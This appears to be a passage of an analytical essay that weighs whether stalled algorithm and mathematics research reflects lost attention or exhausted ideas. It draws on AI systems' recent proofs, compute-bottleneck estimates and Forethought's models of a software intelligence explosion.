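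The unreleased model behind the October results has since settled part of one of the 68 problems. The problem asks how many colours are needed to paint the plane so that no two points one unit apart have the same colour. Mathematicians already knew the answer was five, six or seven. *What the Machine Invented* (Xie, 2026) lists a proof that five are not enough.

### Attention and outcome

The table compares earlier expert attention to each problem with the result when AI systems tried it. It also gives each explanation's prediction in its simplest form.

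| Earlier attention | AI makes progress | AI fails |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Attention explanation: common. Exhaustion explanation: uncommon. Example: Erdős problem 728 | Attention explanation: uncommon. Exhaustion explanation: common. Example: most of the 700 problems in the Aletheia run |
| High | Attention explanation: uncommon, because effort was never short. Exhaustion explanation: rare, and the gains are small. Example: matrix multiplication | Both explanations: common. Example: P versus NP |

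Both explanations predict that AI will usually fail on well-studied problems. A large success on one is therefore evidence against the exhausted-ideas explanation, but it doesn't support the lost-attention explanation either. It better fits a field where many researchers were still working and plenty of ideas remained, but the researchers kept refining methods that had reached their limit.

AI still failed to solve most of the well-studied problems. That is weak evidence that ideas had run out, because a failed attempt can also mean that the model wasn't good enough. In Epoch AI's test, four of the five models solved none of the 68 problems, but the fifth, GPT-6 Astra, disproved problem 74 in all six of its attempts, once for only $47.

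Neglected problems should better distinguish lost attention from exhausted ideas. AI success rates on the obscure Erdős problems were below 3%, but those runs used much weaker systems than OpenAI's October model. Comparing those rates with that model's 9% would mostly measure a year of progress in AI.

### More effort, or a different kind of search?

A serious objection to treating any of this as a test of research effort is that AI systems may contribute more than extra hours. Some of the Erdős solutions suggested that they also bring wider reading, and they may search in ways that people don't. If so, their successes don't prove that people had looked too little.

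The amount of work involved supports the objection. Leech and colleagues estimate that each October result took about three hours of computing, or very roughly 1 to 20 million tokens (word fragments). A person reading 250 words a minute would need about 1,000 hours, or half a working year, to read 20 million tokens. Counting the failed attempts multiplies this by about eleven. Specialists had spent far more time than even that on many of these problems, so if they had lacked only hours, they should have succeeded first.

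Wide reading seems to account for part of the difference. Xie examined 38 of the 372 groups of results and repeatedly found established methods applied in new settings. One proof applies a 1983 theorem about maps to a question in group theory, and another applies a 2009 theorem about circuits to number theory. The mathematician Roman Sauer told Proofs and Prompts that a favourite trick of his appears in the solutions to two problems that "could not be farther apart".

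In these cases the ideas had already been published, but perhaps nobody who knew the method was working on the problem. That is closer to lost attention than to exhausted ideas, though hiring more specialists of the same kind might not have helped. Xie chose prominent problems and used AI to assess what was new, so the pattern may not hold for other problems. Adamczewski and Bloom also warn that experts can take a long time to tell a significant new idea from a repackaged old one.

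Access to papers during an attempt may matter less than what a model learned in training. Epoch AI's agents could search 476,000 mathematics papers, but in an earlier test on 492 conjectures about integer sequences, access to that collection did not change accuracy. Those conjectures were mostly obscure, so the literature may have contained little that would help with them.

Better search matters too. Xiaolei Wu, who works on group theory, had tried many times to use ChatGPT to settle a famous question about Thompson's group F. OpenAI's newer model settled it, along with almost all the other major open problems in his field. Wu was already paying attention to the problem and using AI, so the difference was the model or the amount of computing it had.

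Another example is VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of P ≠ NP, which *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026) describes as a central problem since the late 1970s. Anthropic and OpenAI released proofs on the same day in November 2026, with different numerical bounds. OpenAI may have hurried its release after seeing Anthropic's, but two systems still found proofs within a short time, which suggests a new ability more than a lucky idea.

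Still, an idea found by a different kind of search isn't always beyond human reach. Within a month of OpenAI's 9/4 result, Pass had an explicit algorithm, and Amanov and colleagues had extended the proof to every number system of the relevant kind. Their task was much easier because they knew the answer and could start from OpenAI's argument, but specialists were able to understand, simplify and extend the idea quickly.

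The Unique Games proof looks stranger. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked towards proving the conjecture for much of her career, told Aaronson that the proof relies on a "completely new bizarre code". She still thinks there may be a proof with a more natural code. If somebody finds one, the people who had been working on the problem could probably have found the missing idea themselves.

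## What does each explanation predict if automated researchers become abundant?

The AI results of 2025 and 2026 came from short campaigns, often with a single attempt per problem. Automated researchers, meaning AI systems that carry out research tasks with little human help, may become cheap enough for funders to keep hundreds of them working on every open algorithmic problem for years. The effect would depend on why the problems stalled. The table separates three kinds of exhaustion because sustained work would affect each differently.

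| | Lost attention | Rising difficulty | Limit of known methods | Proven limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First gains | Large | Large, unless λ is close to zero | Small until someone finds a new technique, then possibly huge | None in running time |
| How long gains last | As long as the effort does | They fade as the field advances | Until the new technique reaches its own limit | Not applicable |
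| Fields that gain most | Those that lost the most researchers or never had many | Those with the lowest β | Those with a wide gap above the lower bound and only one technique in use | Those where an easier version of the problem would be just as useful |
| Do gains track effort? | Yes, though less than proportionally if researchers duplicate work | At first, then less and less | Hardly; the variety of approaches matters more | No |
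| Evidence against | Effort returns to its old level and progress doesn't | The same effort brings the same growth even after large gains | More work on the old technique brings large gains, or very varied attempts all fail | A faster algorithm, which would expose a mistake or a false assumption in the proof |

As in the two-field example, the first gains don't distinguish lost attention from rising difficulty. Suppose λ is 0.5 and research effort rises 100-fold in a field that is growing by 5% a year. Growth jumps to 50% whatever the value of β. If β is 0, growth stays at 50%. If β is 1, it falls back to 5% after about 18 years, when the algorithm is ten times as efficient. If β is 4, it falls back to 5% after four and a half years, and the total gain is less than twofold.

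Most algorithm families improve in rare jumps, so a forecast for them has to count improvements. By Liu's classification, about 41 of the MIT families are not already optimal, and roughly 20% of those improved in the 2010s. With 100 times the effort and λ = 0.5, the lost-attention explanation predicts about 91 improvements in the first decade and another 91 in the second. If each improvement instead makes the next one 30% less likely, the forecast is about 70 in the first decade and 44 in the second. Both first-decade figures are far above the eight or so improvements of the 2010s, so the drop between decades is a better test of the two explanations. It is also more reliable than either total, because some of the 41 families may already be at limits that nobody has proved.

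Large gains in neglected fields would not prove that neglect caused their stalls, either. Suppose a funder adds 1,000 automated researchers to a field with 10 people and the same number to a field with 1,000. Effort rises 101-fold in the small field and doubles in the large one. With λ = 0.5, growth rises about tenfold in the first and by 41% in the second, even if the fields are equally hard. A fair comparison would raise effort by the same proportion in both.

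Automated researchers make fair comparisons much easier. Historical data are hard to interpret because people choose topics by what they expect to find, whereas an AI system works on whatever it is assigned. A funder could randomly assign stalled problems to receive $100, $1,000 or $10,000 of attempts. If the same system made all the attempts, comparing the groups would give an estimate of λ without the bias that comes from people choosing their own topics.

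A similar experiment could test whether known methods have reached their limit. Half the automated researchers on a problem would refine the best existing technique, and the other half would be barred from using it. If the first group found many improvements, as people did when they returned to the simplex method, the technique had not been exhausted. If the first group found almost nothing and the second occasionally made a big advance, the field had been stuck on one approach, as matrix multiplication was before AI lowered the exponent to 9/4.

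Once an algorithm matches a proven lower bound, more researchers can't improve the growth rate of its running time, though they may still shrink the constants. But they can also prove new lower bounds, and this may be the most useful thing they do to explain why fields stall. If AI systems close most gaps between the best algorithm and the best lower bound by finding faster algorithms, those fields had room for improvement, whereas if they mostly raise the lower bound, the fields had stalled near their limits. This test doesn't require knowing how many people had worked on each problem. Early results would probably favour faster algorithms, though, because a faster algorithm takes only one good method, while a lower bound has to rule out every possible faster method.

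### Work that is hard to divide

Adding researchers helps a field only if they can do different useful work at the same time. The Jones law accounts for some duplicated work through λ, but it still implies that a field can reach any growth rate by hiring enough people. The economist Trammell (2026) argues that this can't be right in a report for Epoch AI, *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*. Engineers could not double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, however many joined the team, because they have to find, build and test each improvement, usually over several rounds.

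In Trammell's model, progress depends on whichever is scarcer, research effort or "parallelization technology", which covers the tools for dividing up work, coordinating it and combining the results, such as software that manages a team of AI agents. Trammell thinks a lack of researchers has usually been the tighter constraint, but that automation could reverse this.

Even AI research can't be divided among an unlimited number of researchers, for two main reasons. Some experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones, and more computers don't shorten that wait unless they are also faster. Researchers also have to learn from each other's results and avoid repeating each other's work. Automated researchers should be better at this than people because they can start with the same knowledge and share complete records of their work. Trammell expects a large one-time rise in the number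 of researchers that can usefully work together. But copies of one model tend to share biases, so a hundred of them may explore fewer directions than a much smaller group of people who disagree.

A ceiling of this kind would be easy to mistake for exhausted ideas. Suppose a field with λ = 0.5 can use at most 1,000 researchers at once, and its number rises from 100 to 100,000. Progress becomes about three times as fast, rather than the 32 times predicted by the Jones law. An analyst unaware of the ceiling would estimate λ at 0.17 and might decide that there was little left to find. The analyst could distinguish the two by tracking progress over time, because it continues at the new rate if the work is merely hard to divide but fades if the field is exhausted.

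Research on algorithms may be slowed less than most research by long chains of work in which each step must wait for the one before. Leech and colleagues estimate that each of OpenAI's October results took only about three hours of computing. If so, solving those problems didn't require such chains, though the problems the model failed to solve may well require them.

### Scarce computing power

Designing algorithms on paper takes few experiments, so automated researchers doing this work would mainly need the computing power to run themselves. When developers improve a program by testing it, experiments can be scarcer than researchers. The λ of 0.39 that Erdil and colleagues found for Stockfish, for example, describes the effect of more tests, not more programmers. A thousand extra programmers might add little if they had to share the same test computers.

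In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure how easily researchers can substitute for computing power in AI research, a quantity called the elasticity of substitution, σ. If σ is above 1, extra researchers can largely make up for a shortage of computing power, for example by designing smaller and better experiments. If it is below 1, the shortage limits research however many researchers there are.

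One way to estimate σ is to look at how companies' purchases change with prices. Whitfill and Wu collected data on staff, wages and computing at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, for a total of 27 yearly observations. Computing became far cheaper relative to staff, and the companies bought far more of it per employee. This gives a σ of 2.58, so computing and staff look like good substitutes.

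In a second model, researchers need experiments close to the size of the company's latest AI models. Those AI models kept growing, so each experiment became more expensive even as computing became cheaper. The estimated σ is −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the theory, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

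Neither result is strong. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computing, so they assumed it was always a third as large as the computing used for training, based on one report about OpenAI in 2024. As they point out, this amounts to assuming in the second model that the number of large experiments never changed, although that number is one of the two inputs whose effect they want to measure. The first model has better data, but adding the size of the latest AI models to the equation changed the answer, which should not have happened if the model were correct.

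A moderate shortage of computing power would cap progress without stopping it. According to Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, a version of the same formula with σ at about 0.83 implies that an unlimited supply of superintelligent AI researchers would speed up AI software progress only about 30-fold. That is a severe limit for a theory of endless acceleration, but it would still allow about 30 years' worth of progress in a year.

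### Invention

Automated researchers may also be able to refine methods but rarely invent them. If so, making them abundant would help fields that lack researchers but do little for fields whose methods have reached their limit. The new approach to matrix multiplication shows that an AI model can sometimes invent a method, but mathematics may be an unusually favourable case.

Tao (2026) argues in *Math 2.0*, his slides from October, that AI has succeeded in mathematics because computers can check proofs, proofs need no real-world experiments, and good training data are plentiful. He adds that AI does much worse at tasks that are subjective, depend on the real world or have little data. Research on algorithms with proven running times shares most of the advantages of mathematics. Research on new ways to train AI models does not, because researchers can test their ideas only through slow, noisy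 experiments and must judge which disappointing results to pursue. Success with proofs is therefore weak evidence that automated researchers could invent a new training method.

### When effort uses up the problems

Abundant effort can also cause exhaustion. Tao (2026) warned in a post on 8 September that AI is mining mathematics' good open problems "in a non-renewable fashion", so that they may become scarce. He compares this scarcity to a shortage of drinking water in a country surrounded by ocean. There are infinitely many possible problems, such as finding a very distant digit of pi, but very few are hard enough to teach mathematicians something, easy enough to solve and connected to other questions.

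Suppose a field has 100 good open problems, and each year people pose ten new ones and solve ten. AI systems then raise the number solved to 100 a year. The open problems run out in just over a year. After that the field can solve only the ten new problems that people pose each year, which is its old pace, with perhaps many times the effort. Measured research productivity would collapse because the field was short of questions, though an economist might conclude that the problems had got harder.

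Later in the same thread, Tao writes that promising problems are now the scarce resource. Even a rumour that someone is working on one can attract a huge amount of AI effort, which finishes the problem before the original project has time to develop. Mathematicians may therefore stop sharing their best questions. That would make the shortage worse, since people often find new problems while working on each other's old ones. Tao also complains that AI companies don't publish their failures, so nobody can tell which problems are still beyond AI and therefore safe to build a research project on.

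The shortage is a risk more than an established fact. Tao also writes in the October slides that most problems at the frontier of mathematics remain unsolved even after enormous amounts of computing, and that the frontier will always expand. Calegari (2026), in *Mathematics has changed. Let's act like it*, writes that OpenAI's October papers made "barely a dent" in the general problems of the Langlands program, a large web of conjectures that connects number theory with other parts of mathematics. Calegari also thinks that solving all of those problems would not finish number theory, just as the periodic table did not finish chemistry.

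The Erdős problems are a clearer case of a non-renewable stock, because Erdős can't pose new ones. At 16 solutions a month, the 652 that were open in August 2026 would last less than three and a half years, though the remaining ones are presumably harder. Algorithm research is less likely to run out of questions, because each new method leaves open whether an even faster one exists, until someone proves a lower bound that rules it out. The supply of open algorithm families could still shrink if AI systems prove lower bounds faster than people find new things to compute.

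### What stalled algorithms imply for AI software

AI software is an unusual field because progress in it can produce more researchers. If a better method halves the computing power an AI system needs, the same computers can run twice as many automated researchers to look for the next improvement. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) examines whether this loop could keep accelerating AI progress without new hardware, which would be a software intelligence explosion.

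In the simplest model, the course of progress depends on r, the number of times efficiency eventually doubles for each doubling of researchers. When the researchers are automated, each doubling of efficiency also doubles their number, so progress accelerates if r is above 1 and gradually dies out if it is below 1. Forethought estimates that the efficiency of large language models has been doubling about every six months, probably faster than the research effort behind it, which implies that r is above 1.

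Forethought also used the MIT algorithm families as an outside check. On very large inputs, about a quarter of them doubled in efficiency every one to three years, and another quarter doubled more than once a year. Nearly half barely improved, which suggests that AI software could stall too, but how strongly it suggests this depends on why those families stalled.

If most algorithm families stalled because researchers left, progress stopped well before the ideas ran out, and AI software could have much further to go than the record of older algorithms suggests. If most of them instead stopped at proven limits, as Liu's figures suggest, their record is still weak evidence that AI progress will stall. Sorting has a proven lower bound because it is a precisely defined problem, unlike "build a more capable AI system". Stronger evidence for a stall would come from families that kept their researchers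 and had room left to improve, but still slowed down.

Lost attention is unlikely to explain a slowdown in AI software, because the number of people and the amount of money in the field have grown enormously. A slowdown there would suggest harder ideas, exhausted methods or scarce computing power, and automated researchers would help less with any of these than with a lack of people. Steady progress wouldn't show that AI ideas are as easy to find as ever, since computer chips improved steadily while the research effort behind them grew many times over.

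### How fast could the loop run?

Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) quantifies the loop, starting when an AI company can replace each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems that think 30 times as fast. This multiplies the company's research labour by 900 while its computing power stays fixed. From surveys of AI researchers and other rough evidence, Forethought guesses that software progress would become 2 to 32 times as fast, with a median of 8. The median implies steep diminishing returns to labour, equivalent to a λ of only about 0.3.

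With r above 1, the ordinary Jones law would make software infinitely efficient in a finite time. Forethought avoids this by assuming a ceiling 6 to 16 orders of magnitude above the starting efficiency. Its r, which already accounts for fixed computing power, starts between 0.4 and 3.6, with a median of 1.2, then falls by the same amount with every doubling of efficiency until it reaches zero at the ceiling. In the Jones law, this means β rises without limit as software approaches the ceiling.

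The model gives about a 60% chance that software improvements alone would compress more than three years of AI progress into one, and about a 20% chance that they would compress more than ten. A year of AI progress here means the progress made in a recent year from better software and more computing power combined. Forethought says it doesn't put much faith in the specific numbers.

Forethought assumes that software efficiency has recently doubled every three months, counting new abilities as well as compute savings. Automation cuts this to about 11 days. With median values, r falls below 1 only a sixth of the way to the ceiling, so the doubling time barely shortens before it starts to lengthen, and by the end of the year it is about two months. Efficiency doubles about 22 times in that year, compared with four times at the recent pace and about ten times if the number of automated researchers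 had stayed at its starting level. The loop therefore adds about 12 doublings, but in this case it mainly offsets rising difficulty and produces very little acceleration.

The ceiling is probably the weakest part of the model. Forethought estimates that AI training could improve by about four powers of ten before it matched the efficiency of human learning. Any estimate of improvement beyond that is largely guesswork about how much better than human learning software could be. Most experts were wrong about the limit of matrix multiplication after more than fifty years of work on one precisely defined number, so a range of 6 to 16 powers of ten for AI may be too narrow.

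The bottlenecks could matter even more than the ceiling. Whitfill and Wu show that the condition for an explosion depends on σ. If researchers can easily replace computing power (σ above 1), r only has to exceed 1. At σ = 1, the threshold for r rises with the weight of computing. If that weight is two thirds, r has to exceed 3, which is well above the middle estimates for computer vision and reinforcement learning. If σ is below 1, an explosion requires ideas to get easier to find as software improves. Whitfill and Wu consider that implausible, because progress would then explode even with a constant number of human researchers.

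Trammell adds that a growing population of researchers must be kept usefully busy. If the tools for dividing up work improve as fast as research effort grows, the usual forecast holds. If they improve more slowly than that but faster than the technology as a whole, an explosion still happens, but later. If they improve more slowly still, automation may raise the growth rate once without making it accelerate indefinitely. Nobody has good estimates of how fast these tools improve, so even a confident estimate that r is above 1 would not establish whether or when an explosion will happen.

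*When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, describes a workshop where experts disagreed about how quickly AI research would be automated and how much that would matter. More modelling is unlikely to settle the disagreement, because every side fits similar equations to the same poor data. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports that Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill argued in November 2025 that experiments are now the best way to make progress on the question. For example, a laboratory could randomly assign researchers computing budgets of different sizes and measure how much the smaller budgets slow their work.

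Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and measuring how far each group gets in a fixed time. The time should be short because a group that gets far ahead also faces harder problems, which would make the effects of λ and β hard to separate. The point where extra agents stop helping would show how far the work can be divided, and repeating the test with better coordination software would show how quickly that point moves. The same test would work on a stalled algorithm family and cost much less. For AI software, results from a small model may not hold for the largest ones, and checking that would take about as much computing power as training a leading model.
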